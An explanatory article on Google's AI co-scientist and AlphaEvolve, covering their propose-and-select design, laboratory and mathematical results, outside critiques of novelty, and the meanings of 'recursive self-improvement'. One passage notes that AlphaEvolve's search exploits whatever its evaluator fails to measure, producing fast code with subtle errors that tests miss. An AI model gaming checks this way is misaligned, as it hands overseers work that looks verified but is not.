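# Google's AI co-scientist and AlphaEvolve: the claims, the independent checks and the question of recursive self-improvement

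## What Google announced in 2025 and the ideas behind it

The AI co-scientist and AlphaEvolve are two research systems that Google presented in 2025. Both run on Gemini, Google's family of large language models (LLMs). Teams at Google Research, Google DeepMind and Google Cloud built the AI co-scientist, which takes a research goal written in ordinary language and returns a ranked set of hypotheses with proposed experiments. AlphaEvolve, from Google DeepMind, takes a working computer program and a way of scoring it, and returns a program that scores higher. People discuss the two together partly because they share a design and partly because Google described both in terms of AI improving itself. The co-scientist's developers credited it with "recursive self-improvement", and AlphaEvolve shortened the training of the Gemini models on which it runs.

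An LLM is a neural network trained to predict text. Given the opening lines of a function that sorts a list, it will produce the remaining lines, and given a question about leukaemia, it will produce a fluent account of why some drug might help. The prediction step doesn't check whether the code runs or the account is right. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026), a review of the field, says that "linguistic plausibility is only weakly connected to truth", so a model may present a known idea as new, contradict the primary evidence, or invent a mechanism with no physical meaning.

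An agent is an LLM with a role, instructions and tools, run in repeated steps towards a goal. One agent in the co-scientist has instructions to act as a peer reviewer. It reads a hypothesis, searches the web for earlier work and writes a critique.

Test-time compute is the computation used when a trained model answers, as opposed to the computation used to train it. Suppose a user asks a model for a hundred answers to the same question, asks it to criticise each one, and keeps the best. This takes about two hundred model calls instead of one, and does not change the model. *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2025) presents its system as a large-scale use of test-time compute.

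An evaluator is a program that runs a proposed solution and returns a numerical score without human judgement. The white paper *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) gives the mathematical example of finding the largest possible graph (a network of points and connecting lines) with a given property. The evaluator runs the candidate program to build a graph, checks that the graph has the property, and returns the graph's size as the score.

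### Propose, select, repeat

Both systems run the same cycle. An LLM produces many candidates, and a selection step ranks them. The better ones go back into the LLM's prompt with some record of how they fared, and the LLM produces variations on them, which then go through selection too. Computer scientists call this evolutionary search and borrow terms from biology to describe it. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), a later study that used AlphaEvolve on a large set of mathematical problems, describes an LLM that "mutates" the better programs in a population and an evaluator that serves as the "fitness function". The co-scientist has the same parts under other names. Google DeepMind's *Co-Scientist* (2026) groups the system's agents into those that generate ideas, those that debate them and those that evolve the winners.

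Making many attempts can produce an improvement even when a model rarely succeeds. If, for illustration, a model produces a real improvement once in a thousand attempts, a single request will almost certainly fail, but 5,000 independent attempts have a little over a 99% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.999^5000). Roughly 4,995 of those attempts will still fail, so the few successes are useful only if the selection step can identify them. Unlike plain repetition, feeding the selected results back in lets small gains accumulate, because the next attempt starts from a better program or hypothesis.

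So the quality of the cycle's results is limited by its selection step. If that step makes a consistent mistake, more rounds will produce candidates that get selected because of the mistake, rather than correct it.

### Running code or asking another model

The two systems evaluate their candidates differently. AlphaEvolve generates programs, which ordinary code scores by running them. The co-scientist generates hypotheses in prose, and a hypothesis about liver fibrosis, for example, can't be run to see whether it is true. Instead, further LLM calls compare hypotheses in pairs, and each hypothesis has an Elo rating, a score borrowed from chess that rises with wins and falls with losses. Gottweis and Natarajan (2025) state in *Accelerating scientific breakthroughs with an AI co-scientist* that this rating "is not based on an independent ground truth". Independent testing happens later, outside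 the cycle, when a laboratory tests a few candidates that human experts have chosen.

Novikov and colleagues draw the same contrast. They write that scoring by code lets them "substantially sidestep LLM hallucinations", so the search can continue for a large number of steps. The main limitation they name is that AlphaEvolve needs an automated evaluator. This rules out any task that needs manual experiments, so they concentrated on mathematics, computer science and the tuning of computer systems.

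In practice, the two approaches overlap a little. AlphaEvolve's users can add criteria that an LLM grades, such as the simplicity of a program, and the co-scientist's agents can search the web and scientific databases. Novikov and colleagues also suggest linking the two approaches, with LLMs commenting on high-level ideas before the work moves on to code that a machine can test. But AlphaEvolve still ranks programs mostly by running them, while the co-scientist ranks ideas mostly by having an LLM compare them.

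*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* recommends separating the generation of hypotheses from their acceptance. The generator should propose a wide range of hypotheses, and independent modules should then look up the nearest prior work, test logical consistency, identify decisive experiments and reject hypotheses that no observation could distinguish. AlphaEvolve comes close to this for the problems it can handle, because its evaluator is independent of the LLM. The co-scientist also separates the roles, but in the published study Gottweis and colleagues used Gemini 2.0 models for all of its agents. The agent that writes a hypothesis and the agent that reviews it could therefore both miss an error that Gemini learned in training. Access to outside literature reduces that risk but doesn't remove it.

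Execution has its own weakness, because a score measures only what someone thought to measure. InfoQ (2026), a software news site, warned in its coverage of AlphaEvolve's commercial release that the search "will exploit anything the evaluator fails to measure". Its example is fast code with subtle errors that the tests miss. Much of the human work therefore shifts to writing the evaluator. In *Solve harder problems with AlphaEvolve, now available to everyone on Google Cloud*, Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius (2026) write that customers of the commercial version must supply a starting program, with the parts open to change marked, and a script that compiles, tests and scores each new candidate.

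### AlphaTensor and FunSearch

AlphaEvolve had two predecessors at DeepMind. AlphaTensor, from October 2022, looked for faster ways to multiply matrices (grids of numbers), an operation underlying most of modern computing. Methods are usually compared by how many individual multiplications they need. *Discovering novel algorithms with AlphaTensor* (Fawzi, Balog and colleagues, 2022) describes how DeepMind turned the search into a single-player game. The board is a three-dimensional array of numbers that records how far the current algorithm is from being correct, and each move corresponds to an instruction in the algorithm. When every entry on the board reaches zero, the moves give a provably correct algorithm, and fewer moves mean fewer multiplications. For multiplying a 4×5 matrix by a 5×5 matrix, the schoolbook method takes 100 multiplications, and people had reduced that to 80. AlphaTensor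 found a method that takes 76.

AlphaTensor learned by reinforcement learning, which means it played a game repeatedly and adjusted towards moves that led to better results. The game involved only matrix multiplication, and AlphaTensor contained no LLM.

FunSearch followed in December 2023 and added an LLM. *FunSearch* (Fawzi and Romera Paredes, 2023) describes a loop that paired PaLM 2, an earlier Google model, with an automated evaluator. The user supplied a starting program and a scoring procedure; the LLM wrote new versions, and the best were kept in a pool for it to build on. Its best-known result was on the cap set problem, which is to find the largest set of points in a high-dimensional grid with no three on a line. In some settings, FunSearch found larger sets than anyone had before. It also beat standard rules of thumb for packing items into as few bins as possible, a problem similar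 to assigning jobs to machines in a data centre.

AlphaEvolve is recognisably FunSearch on a larger scale. The white paper compares the two roughly as follows.

| | FunSearch | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|
| Code under revision | one function, up to 10–20 lines | a whole file, up to hundreds of lines |
| Programming language | Python | any |
| Scoring one candidate | at most 20 minutes on one processor | can take hours, in parallel, on specialised chips |
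| LLM samples needed | millions | thousands |
| Goals | one metric | several metrics at once |
| Effect of a larger LLM | no benefit | benefit from the strongest models |

The table is the developers' account of their own progress, and several rows record the ordinary growth of a program from one version to the next. The drop from millions of samples to thousands matters more, because it makes slow evaluations practical. AlphaEvolve can therefore work on problems where scoring a single candidate means training a small neural network. The last row also matters, because it bears on self-improvement. AlphaEvolve gets better when its LLM does, which was not true of FunSearch. If AlphaEvolve also helps to produce a better LLM, AlphaEvolve can get some of the benefit.

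### From announcement to general release

- **19 February 2025.** Google announced the AI co-scientist and invited research organisations to apply for access through a Trusted Tester Program. The preprint appeared the same month under the title *Towards an AI co-scientist*.
- **14 May 2025.** Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) announced the second system, with a white paper dated two days later. The company was planning early access for selected academics.
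- **9 December 2025.** Google Cloud opened a private preview of AlphaEvolve to customers, as Vuskovic and Nawalgaria (2025), in *AlphaEvolve on Google Cloud*, announced.
- **19 May 2026.** *Nature* published the co-scientist paper, with the system now named simply Co-Scientist. On the same day Google DeepMind said that individual researchers would get access over the following weeks through an experimental tool, Hypothesis Generation.
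- **9 July 2026.** AlphaEvolve became available to every Google Cloud customer, according to Beyer (2026), in *We're rolling out AlphaEvolve widely to solve Google Cloud customers' hardest problems*.

The experiments in both original papers used Gemini 2.0, while Google Cloud's *AlphaEvolve API reference* now lists models from the Gemini 3 and Gemini 4 generations. The 2025 results therefore show what the designs achieved with weaker models than customers now use. AlphaEvolve's design is also no longer Google's alone. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* lists three open-source frameworks that followed its release, OpenEvolve, ShinkaEvolve and DeepEvolve.

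### Three meanings of "self-improvement"

Google's publications use the language of self-improvement freely, and it covers claims of very different size.

The most modest kind of self-improvement is answers getting better within a single run. Gottweis and colleagues found that hypotheses from late in a run had higher Elo ratings than those from early on. They attribute the rise to feedback loops "that enable recursive self-improvement", a phrase they use again in their conclusion. The hypotheses improve, but Gemini's weights, the numbers that training fixes, don't change, so the system starts on a new research goal with the same model as before. The feedback is a written summary, in which one agent describes which arguments tended to win and lose, and this shapes what the other agents do next. The term "test-time compute" describes this process well enough. Because the Elo ratings are the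 system's own, the rise shows that later hypotheses win more of its comparisons, which is weaker than showing that more of them are true.

AlphaEvolve's developers make a different claim, that the tool sped up the training of its own underlying model. AlphaEvolve found a faster way to run one kernel, a small and heavily used routine, which cut Gemini's training time by about 1%. Unlike a better list of hypotheses, this gain lasts after the run ends and applies to later models. But faster training makes a model more capable only if the developers use the time saved for more training or more experiments. Novikov and colleagues call the gains "moderate" and say the feedback loop takes "on the order of months".

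In most discussions of AI's future, recursive self-improvement has a much stronger meaning, in which an AI system helps build a more capable successor and that successor does the same. The idea goes back at least to the 1960s, when the mathematician I. J. Good speculated about machines that could design better machines. The process can sustain itself only if each generation gains enough capability to produce the next advance, even as the easy advances run out. Neither of the 2025 papers reports such a process. AI companies have since handed a growing share of their coding and research to LLMs, though people still do part of the work.

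The white paper does suggest one way that improvement within a run could lead to more capable successors. AlphaEvolve gets results from Gemini that Gemini does not reach when simply asked many times. Developers could train the next Gemini to produce those results directly, a technique known as distillation, and Novikov and colleagues expect this would probably improve the next AlphaEvolve too. In May 2025 they described distillation as a natural next step that they had not yet taken.

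## The AI co-scientist: how it ranks hypotheses and what the laboratory tests showed

An LLM selects the hypotheses in the AI co-scientist, so the system's value depends on whether those it ranks highly do better in laboratory tests than the ideas scientists would have had without it. The fullest account of the system is the *Nature* paper by Gottweis and colleagues, received in March 2025 and accepted in May 2026.

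### From a research goal to a ranked list

Gottweis and colleagues use amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a fatal disease of the nerves that control movement, as their running example. A scientist asks how chemical changes to the nuclear pore complex, the gateway into a cell's nucleus, might cause ALS. The request can be a single sentence or come with hundreds of papers attached. The system turns the request into a plan that lists the scientist's constraints and the criteria for a good answer, such as novelty and feasibility, and later uses those criteria to rank hypotheses.

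The Supervisor agent queues tasks and assigns them to the other agents, which work in parallel. It periodically counts the hypotheses, pending reviews and finished comparisons, and checks whether new or reworked hypotheses are doing better. It uses these figures to decide which agents to run more often and when to stop.

The Generation agent writes the first hypotheses. It may search the web and build on what it finds, or simulate a debate among experts and write up the resulting idea.

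The Reflection agent acts as a peer reviewer. Its first review uses no outside tools and discards ideas that are plainly flawed or already known. The remaining ideas get a full review with a literature search. The agent can also break a hypothesis into its assumptions, check each one separately, and judge whether the hypothesis still holds if one of them is wrong. In another kind of review, which seems shakier, the agent works through a mechanism or experiment step by step in text, on the premise that LLMs "may have developed an internal world model of science".

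Gottweis and colleagues tested how literature search affects the Reflection agent's novelty scores by giving it ideas that other people had already published, which should score low. The average score was 6.14 out of 10 without search and 2.38 with it.

The Ranking agent then runs a tournament, comparing two hypotheses at a time and picking a winner. For the leading hypotheses it simulates a debate over several turns, and for the rest it makes a single quick comparison. The debates require more computation, but they reduce LLMs' tendency to favour an option because of its position in the prompt. The Proximity agent measures how similar the hypotheses are, which helps to remove duplicates and lets the Ranking agent mostly compare similar hypotheses.

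The Evolution agent writes new hypotheses based on the top-ranked ones. It might combine two, simplify one to make it easier to test, or write one that deliberately differs from the rest. The originals stay in the tournament and the new versions have to win their own matches, so a bad revision can't replace a good idea.

Finally, the Meta-review agent summarises the patterns in the reviews and debates, and the system adds this summary to the other agents' prompts for the next round. Suppose 90% of the reviews of a proposed ALS drug mention that it may not get from the blood into the brain. The summary would then include an instruction for the Reflection agent to check this every time. At the end of the run, the Meta-review agent compiles an overview for the scientist. The scientist can step in at any stage and enter their own hypotheses.

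### What the Elo rating measures

Every new hypothesis starts with an Elo rating of 1,200. In the standard Elo system, if hypothesis A has rating R_A and hypothesis B has rating R_B, the expected score of A against B is

E_A = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

If there are no draws, this is the probability that A wins. For a hypothesis rated 1,400 against one rated 1,200, the exponent is −0.5, and the expected score is 1/(1 + 0.316), or about 0.76. After the match, points move from the loser to the winner, with more points moving if the result was unexpected. If the maximum transfer is 32 points, a common setting in chess, the favourite here gains about 8 points by winning and loses about 24 by losing.

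The 0.76 is the probability that Gemini will prefer one hypothesis to the other, not the probability that either is true. The formula uses only the differences between ratings, so a tournament of only wrong hypotheses would still produce a clear leader. Elo also assumes that all competitors can be ranked on a single scale, which is false if A tends to beat B, B tends to beat C, and C tends to beat A. Gottweis and colleagues acknowledge that the method has limitations and use it as a proxy for relative ranking.

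### Automated tests and a small expert test

The largest test covered 203 research goals, mostly in biomedicine. The researchers divided each run into ten equal periods and compared the ratings of the hypotheses from each. Both the best rating and the average of the top ten kept rising, with no sign of levelling off.

For a harder test, seven biomedical researchers wrote 15 goals in their own fields, along with their best guesses at the answers. The tournament ranked those guesses alongside the co-scientist's hypotheses and answers from five models of late 2024 and early 2025, including OpenAI's o1 and o3-mini-high and DeepSeek R1. The co-scientist eventually rated higher than both the other models and the human guesses. Gottweis and colleagues add that o3-mini-high and DeepSeek R1 were competitive while using much less computation.

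Both tests use the system's own rating as the measure, so the rise may show only that the hypotheses were coming to suit Gemini's preferences. The researchers also had four LLMs, two of them from OpenAI, judge the answers to the 15 goals, and all four preferred the co-scientist's. That makes a preference unique to Gemini a less likely explanation, but the judges were still LLMs assessing written answers.

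Some tests of individual agents did use questions with known answers. Gottweis and colleagues measured how well the Reflection agent's scores separated right answers from wrong ones on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. With search, the result was 0.651, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, which means the agent scored a right answer above a wrong one roughly 65% of the time. The test used Gemini 2.0 Flash, a small model by current standards, and a newer one would probably do better. But it suggests that the reviewing behind the 2025 results was only modestly good at telling true from false.

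For 11 of the 15 goals, the experts who had set them ranked answers from four systems without knowing which system had produced each. The co-scientist's average rank was 2.36, where 1 is best and 2.5 is the average of all four ranks. It scored 3.64 out of 5 for novelty and 3.09 for impact. These were the best results of the four systems, but the lead is small. If the experts had ranked the answers at random, any given system would have averaged 2.36 or better about four times in ten. Gottweis and colleagues say that reliable conclusions need further studies.

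### Leukaemia: eight drugs in a dish

The laboratory tests avoid the problem of LLMs judging LLMs. In the first set, the researchers looked for existing drugs that might treat acute myeloid leukaemia (AML), an aggressive blood cancer. The co-scientist searched a list of 2,300 approved drugs, and oncologists chose five from its 30 top-ranked suggestions. Three of the five (binimetinib, pacritinib and cerivastatin) inhibited leukaemia cells, while pravastatin and dimethyl fumarate did not.

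There was already some evidence for these candidates. Binimetinib, a melanoma drug, had been through a phase II trial in AML, where it showed limited benefit on its own in heavily pretreated patients whose tumours had a RAS mutation. Gottweis and colleagues reply that the co-scientist proposed a different use, as an early treatment for patients who had not yet had chemotherapy. But when they later asked the system where binimetinib might fit in practice, it picked out "frail, heavily pretreated patients", a group close to the one that had benefited little in the trial.

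The researchers then asked for candidates with no earlier preclinical evidence in AML. Experts again chose which to test, and of the three they picked (nanvuranlat, KIRA6 and leflunomide), only KIRA6 had much effect. Its IC50 (the concentration that produces half of a drug's maximum inhibition, so a lower number means a more potent drug) varied widely between cell lines.

| Cell line | Type | IC50 of KIRA6 | Sensitivity compared with TK6 |
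|---|---|---|---|
| KG-1a | leukaemia | 10 nM | 18 times higher |
| NOMO-1 | leukaemia | 144 nM | 1.25 times higher |
| TK6 | non-leukaemia control | 180 nM | |
| HL-60 | leukaemia | 870 nM | 4.8 times lower |
| MOLM-13 | leukaemia | 1,750 nM | 9.7 times lower |

Gottweis and colleagues emphasise the 18-fold gap between KG-1a and the control, and suggest that KIRA6 may work best against primitive, stem-like leukaemia cells. They may be right, but they arrived at this explanation after seeing the results. In HL-60 and MOLM-13, a dose large enough to halve the growth of the cancer cells would do more damage to the control cells. Other researchers had already explored KIRA6's target, a stress-response enzyme called IRE1α, in AML, so there was already some reason to try the drug. The co-scientist's output mentioned this work and rated the idea as moderately novel.

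The system also proposed seven drug combinations. In MOLM-13 cells, most combinations had a larger effect than expected from the drugs' separate effects. In KG-1a cells the results were mixed, and some drugs worked against each other.

These hit rates are hard to judge because many cancer drugs kill leukaemia cells in a dish, and there was no matching set of drugs that oncologists had picked without the system. The co-scientist did save time. For the drug combinations, Gottweis and colleagues put the clinician's work at under an hour to write the goal and about three hours to review the output.

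### Liver fibrosis: a comparison with a scientist's choices

Liver fibrosis is the build-up of scar tissue in a damaged liver. In *AI‐Assisted Drug Re‐Purposing for Human Liver Fibrosis*, Guan, Cui and colleagues (2025) asked the co-scientist how epigenomic changes might contribute to fibrosis. These changes alter how a cell packages and marks its DNA, which affects the activity of its genes. The system suggested blocking three types of protein: histone deacetylases (HDACs), DNMT1 and BRD4.

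The team tested drugs against each type on organoids, tiny clusters of human liver cells that form scar-like collagen when exposed to the signalling protein TGFβ. Vorinostat, which blocks HDACs, prevented fibrosis without harming the cells, and so did three drugs that block BRD4. The DNMT1 drug didn't reduce fibrosis and was toxic.

Unlike the leukaemia work, this study had a human comparison. Gary Peltz of Stanford, who led it, chose two other targets from the literature. Drugs against them did not reduce fibrosis in the organoids, although one of the targets had already shown promise in two mouse models. It is encouraging that two of the co-scientist's three targets succeeded and neither of Peltz's did, but five targets is a very small sample. If exactly two of the five were going to work, both would be on the co-scientist's list by chance 30% of the time.

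Vorinostat stood out, and Google DeepMind reported that it blocked 91% of "a damage response that can drive liver scarring". The 91% refers to changes in chromatin, the packaging of DNA, not to scarring itself. Guan and colleagues counted the genes whose chromatin changed after exposure to TGFβ, and vorinostat reduced that number by 91%. Two drugs that the team already knew worked against fibrosis reduced it by 94% and 100%.

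Outside criticism centred on novelty. "There is nothing new here," Steven O'Reilly of the biotech company Alcyomics said in *New Scientist*'s *Can Google's new research assistant AI give scientists 'superpowers'?* (2025), adding that the drugs were all well-established antifibrotics. The literature largely supports the objection. The review *BRD4 inhibition for the treatment of pathological organ fibrosis* (2017) describes experiments in which JQ1, one of the three BRD4 drugs in the study, stopped liver cells from turning into the type that produces scar tissue. A later review, *BRD4* (2024), reports that JQ1 prevented and reversed liver fibrosis in mice. The earlier evidence for vorinostat was thinner, but Guan and colleagues cite work in cells and rodents that also suggested an antifibrotic effect.

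Peltz replied that the co-scientist's choices did better than Peltz's own, even though Peltz's had more evidence behind them. This seems a fair defence of a narrower claim, which is that the system picked promising options out of a scattered literature. The team showed that those options worked in a human liver model, but the system did not discover that these drugs act against fibrosis.

### Bacterial gene transfer: matching an unpublished result

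The best-known test concerned pieces of mobile DNA in bacteria called capsid-forming phage-inducible chromosomal islands (cf-PICIs). A phage is a virus that infects bacteria. Its head carries DNA, and its tail attaches to particular bacteria and injects the DNA. cf-PICIs make their own heads but no tails. They can carry antibiotic-resistance genes. Their presence in many bacterial species puzzled José Penadés and colleagues at Imperial College London, because any one phage infects only a narrow range.

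The team found that cf-PICI heads can join with tails from different phages. Penadés, quoted in Imperial College London's *'Microbial piracy' uncovers new way to fight drug-resistant infections*, calls the elements "a parasite of a parasite". Before the result was public, the team gave the problem to the co-scientist. Two days later, its top-ranked hypothesis was that cf-PICIs interact with a variety of phage tails. Penadés was so surprised that he emailed Google to ask whether it had access to his computer.

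However, as *New Scientist* reported, the system had received a 2023 paper by the same team about how this family of elements steals phage tails to spread. In 2023 the researchers thought the elements could use only tails from phages infecting the same cell. They later learned that the elements can also pick up loose tails outside the cell. The co-scientist therefore started with the central idea and only had to drop the same-cell restriction. *New Scientist* raised the possibility that the system had missed this restriction, which had held the researchers back.

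The way the team posed the question may have helped too. *Horizons*, in *Large language models* (2025), reported that the system received the research question, the introduction to the team's paper and its list of references, which would be more than the "minimal background information" that Gottweis and colleagues describe. People who already know an answer tend to write an introduction that leads towards it.

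Penadés accepted much of this. "Everything was already published, but in different bits," he told *New Scientist*, and the achievement was putting the bits together. He said other AI systems on the market had failed to find the answer, even though some of them had the paper describing it. That is the strongest point in the co-scientist's favour, because it suggests that the question did not fully reveal the answer. The evidence still comes from a single puzzle, and the rival systems date from early 2025.

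The team published two papers in *Cell* in 2025. One reports the laboratory work and establishes that the mechanism is real. The other, *AI mirrors experimental science to uncover a novel mechanism of gene transfer*, covers the comparison with the co-scientist. How much credit the system deserves for the hypothesis depends on how far the hypothesis went beyond the 2023 paper, and biologists could reasonably disagree about that.

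### Conceded limits and later work with instruments

Olivier Elemento of Weill Cornell Medicine drew a similar conclusion about the work as a whole in a commentary for *Nature*. He observed that the validated hypotheses largely recombine facts already in the literature, and left open whether such systems can go further, according to Clinical Laboratory International's *Co-Scientist and Robin AI agents deliver validated leukaemia and eye disease drug* (2026). Recombination can still be useful, since no scientist can read everything.

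Gottweis and colleagues concede several limits. The co-scientist relies on open-access papers, so it can miss earlier work behind paywalls, and it rarely sees negative results because scientists seldom publish them. It can repeat errors from unreliable papers, and it still hallucinates. They call the laboratory validation preliminary and warn that success in cells doesn't guarantee success in patients. They are less careful in one figure caption, where they write that experiments "verified" all of the system's hypotheses. Several of the drugs failed, so this can only mean that experiments tested the hypotheses.

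Outsiders can't rerun the original study exactly because Google has not released the full source code. Gottweis and colleagues cite the code's ties to internal infrastructure, the computation it needs and safety concerns. They have published the prompts and an outline of the program instead. Google had evaluators test the system for misuse involving chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and Google DeepMind says it responded by building filters to flag unethical research goals.

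In August 2026 a large Google team described a version of the co-scientist that works more closely with experiments. *Accelerating Scientific Research with Gemini in the Real-World* (Schmidgall, 2026) reports that the team connected the co-scientist to a partly automated reactor that grows thin materials from reacting gases. The co-scientist designed a safer route to MXenes, a family of layered materials only a few atoms thick. The reactor produced a layered material with structural similarities to a known MXene, but the team has not yet confirmed its atomic structure. The co-scientist also adapted growth recipes to the laboratory's equipment in minutes, and three single-layer semiconductors grew on the first attempt.

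In biology, the system predicted how engineered *E. coli* would spread across a surface at different doses of a chemical that switches genes on. Its predictions matched measurements that the laboratory had not yet published. This resembles the cf-PICI test, but the answer is a set of numbers, which leaves less room for argument over what counts as a match. The team also had 30 experts write 450 double-blind reviews of papers that the system had produced from start to finish. Schmidgall reports that added reliability checks reduced hallucination and plagiarism in those papers.

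## AlphaEvolve: how it evolves programs and how its mathematical results have held up

Checking AlphaEvolve's mathematics doesn't require a laboratory. For example, anyone can expand the formulas in its method for multiplying matrices with 48 multiplications and see whether they work. The disputes have been about whether the results were new, whether they matter, and how much credit belongs to the people who set up the problems.

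### One turn of the loop

A run starts from the user's program and evaluator. The parts of the program that AlphaEvolve may change have to work, but they can be crude. Novikov and colleagues note that one-line functions returning constants are enough.

At each step, the software draws from its database a parent program to modify and a few other earlier programs for ideas. It puts them into a prompt with their scores, instructions and any background the user has added, such as equations or a relevant paper. The 2025 experiments used Gemini 2.0 Flash to produce many suggestions quickly and the slower Gemini 2.0 Pro to produce occasional better ones. The model usually returns edits, each quoting a passage of the existing code and giving a replacement.

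The software applies the edits and runs the result. To save time, it can run easy tests first and drop programs that do badly before the harder ones. A single evaluation can use around 100 hours of computing, spread over many machines. The new program then goes into the database with its score, and the next step begins. The prompts can also evolve. The LLM suggests instructions for itself, and a separate database keeps the ones that work.

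AlphaEvolve's database is designed to keep a variety of programs, because a database of only the top scorers would soon fill up with near copies of one program. Suppose the leading program packs circles in rows, and every small change to it makes the packing worse. A lower-scoring program that works inwards from the corners may be a few edits away from something better, but the loop can make those edits only if that program is still in the database. To maintain variety, AlphaEvolve borrows from MAP-Elites, which sorts candidates by their features and keeps the best of each kind, and from island models, which run several populations side by side with limited exchange between them. Novikov and colleagues also found that using several scores often improved the one they cared about, perhaps because programs that are good in different ways give the LLM more varied examples.

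The developers also tested the design by removing one part at a time. Performance fell when they gave the LLM the same starting program every time, left the background out of the prompt, or used only a small model. The test was not independent and covered two kinds of problem with three runs each, but it suggests that the loop works better than simply asking Gemini many times.

### Evolving a search method

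The obvious way to find, say, a large graph with no triangles is to evolve a program that builds one. This works well if the best graph has a short description, as many elegant mathematical objects do. But an LLM call takes far more computation than adding an edge to a graph and checking the result, so a conventional search can try a huge number of graphs for each one the LLM generates.

In what *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* calls "search mode", AlphaEvolve evolves programs that search for good mathematical objects. The paper used this mode for every problem where the aim was just to find a good object. Each program has a fixed time limit, for instance 100 seconds, and starts from the best object found so far. Its score is the score of the best object it reaches. One slow LLM call can therefore lead to millions of quick trials.

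Methods that make large improvements to a random start work best early in a run, and methods that fine-tune something already good work best later. The final object often comes from a chain of these specialised methods, which would be tedious to design by hand. The evolved programs are hard for people to interpret, although they can still study the object itself.

### From 49 multiplications to 48

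Multiplying two 4×4 matrices by the school method takes 64 multiplications, four for each of the 16 entries in the answer. In 1969 the mathematician Volker Strassen showed that 2×2 matrices need only seven multiplications instead of eight. His method multiplies sums of entries, such as (a₁₁ + a₂₂)(b₁₁ + b₂₂), then adds and subtracts the products to get the answer. A 4×4 matrix is a 2×2 arrangement of 2×2 blocks, so using the method once on the blocks and again within them takes 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications.

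AlphaEvolve reached 48 in search mode. Its starting program was a standard optimiser, which adjusts the coefficients of a candidate formula to reduce the formula's error. Over 15 rounds of changes, AlphaEvolve rewrote much of this optimiser. Its additions included random noise to help the search out of dead ends and a penalty that pushed coefficients towards whole and half numbers. The formula had to be exact, so the evaluator rounded every coefficient to the nearest whole or half number. Otherwise, the search could have scored well with very good approximations.

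Saving one multiplication in 49 sounds trivial, but the saving compounds. To multiply large n×n matrices, cut each into a 4×4 grid of blocks. The formula then needs 48 products of blocks, and the same formula can handle each of those. If M(n) is the total number of multiplications, then

M(n) = 48 × M(n/4), which gives M(n) = n^(log₄ 48) ≈ n^2.792

With 49 multiplications instead of 48, the exponent is 2.807. A 1024×1024 matrix can be divided this way five times, since 4⁵ = 1024.

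| Method | Multiplications for 4×4 | Multiplications for 1024×1024 | Exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| School | 64 | 1,074 million | 3 |
| Strassen, applied twice | 49 | 282 million | 2.807 |
| AlphaEvolve | 48 | 255 million | 2.792 |

The last figure is about 10% below Strassen's. AlphaEvolve also reduced the count for 13 other sizes. For example, the count for multiplying a 3×4 matrix by a 4×7 matrix fell from 66 to 63. For 3×3 matrices, AlphaEvolve only matched the known count of 23.

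### Earlier schemes and complex numbers

Some readers objected that methods with fewer than 49 multiplications already existed. Novikov and colleagues acknowledge this in a footnote and reply that such methods can't be applied recursively to larger matrices. An old identity shows why:

x₁y₁ + x₂y₂ = (x₁ + y₂)(x₂ + y₁) − x₁x₂ − y₁y₂

Each of the 16 entries in a 4×4 product is a sum of four terms, or two such pairs, so the first product on the right is needed 32 times. The products x₁x₂ depend only on a row of the first matrix and the products y₁y₂ only on a column of the second, so 16 of these are enough for all the entries, which brings the total to 48. But expanding the right-hand side gives y₂x₂ where the left-hand side has x₂y₂, and these are equal for numbers but usually not for matrices. The identity therefore fails when the entries are blocks, so the method can't be applied recursively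 to increase the saving on larger matrices.

The record for multiplying two 4×4 matrices with a method that works recursively had stood at 49 multiplications since 1969, except in arithmetic with only 0 and 1, where AlphaTensor had reached 47.

The claim to be first is weaker. Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic (2025), in *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4×4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications*, point to a similar result that Igor Kaporin published in November 2024, six months before AlphaEvolve was announced. Kaporin's result also used complex numbers (numbers involving the square root of −1).

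Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, mainly criticized the use of complex numbers. Davis (2025), in *Some comments on AlphaEvolve*, pointed out that multiplying two complex numbers takes three multiplications of real numbers. For matrices of real numbers, AlphaEvolve's 48 multiplications could therefore require anywhere from 50 to 144 real ones, depending on how many of the 48 were complex.

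Dumas and colleagues removed this problem within weeks. They used the fact that a change of coordinates turns one multiplication method into another with the same number of multiplications. For any invertible matrices U, V and W,

(U⁻¹AV)(V⁻¹BW) = U⁻¹(AB)W

because V and V⁻¹ cancel in the middle. They found a choice of U, V and W that turned AlphaEvolve's formula into one with only rational coefficients. It works in any number system that allows halving. The catalogue entry *Description of fast matrix multiplication algorithm*, hosted by the University of Lille, still lists 48 as the best known count.

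Davis's doubt that the method had much practical value has held up better. Counts of multiplications leave out additions. Strassen's formula has 18 additions and subtractions, so using it twice to multiply 4×4 matrices takes 198. *A more accurate rational non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4×4 matrices* (Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic, 2026), by the same team, gives a version of the 48-multiplication method that has smaller rounding errors than earlier fast methods but takes 284 additions, halvings and similar steps. Applied recursively down to single entries, that version would do about 27% more total arithmetic than Strassen's original when multiplying 1024×1024 matrices. Other variants have less overhead, but the result is still better seen as progress on an old mathematical question than as a faster way to multiply matrices on a computer.

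### The survey of open problems

AlphaEvolve's developers also tried it on more than 50 open problems, mostly suggested by the mathematicians Javier Gómez-Serrano and Terence Tao. It matched the best known construction in about 75% of cases and improved on it in about 20%. These are some of the improvements, with records as of May 2025.

| Problem | Previous record | AlphaEvolve | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
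| Kissing number in 11 dimensions (higher is better) | 592 | 593 | 0.2% |
| Erdős's minimum overlap problem (lower is better) | 0.380926 | 0.380924 | 0.0005% |
| Packing hexagons in a hexagon, outer side (lower is better) | 4.000 | 3.942 | 1.5% |
| Packing circles, sum of radii (higher is better) | 2.6340 | 2.6358 | 0.07% |

The kissing number is the largest number of equal spheres that can touch a central one of the same size without overlapping. In three dimensions it is 12. In 11 dimensions the exact number was unknown, and the one sphere AlphaEvolve added closed 0.36% of the gap between the best known lower bound and the upper bound of 868. The minimum overlap problem asks how to split the whole numbers from 1 to 2n into two equal groups so that the most frequent difference between a member of one group and a member of the other occurs as few times as possible. AlphaEvolve changed the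 best known bound for this problem in the sixth decimal place.

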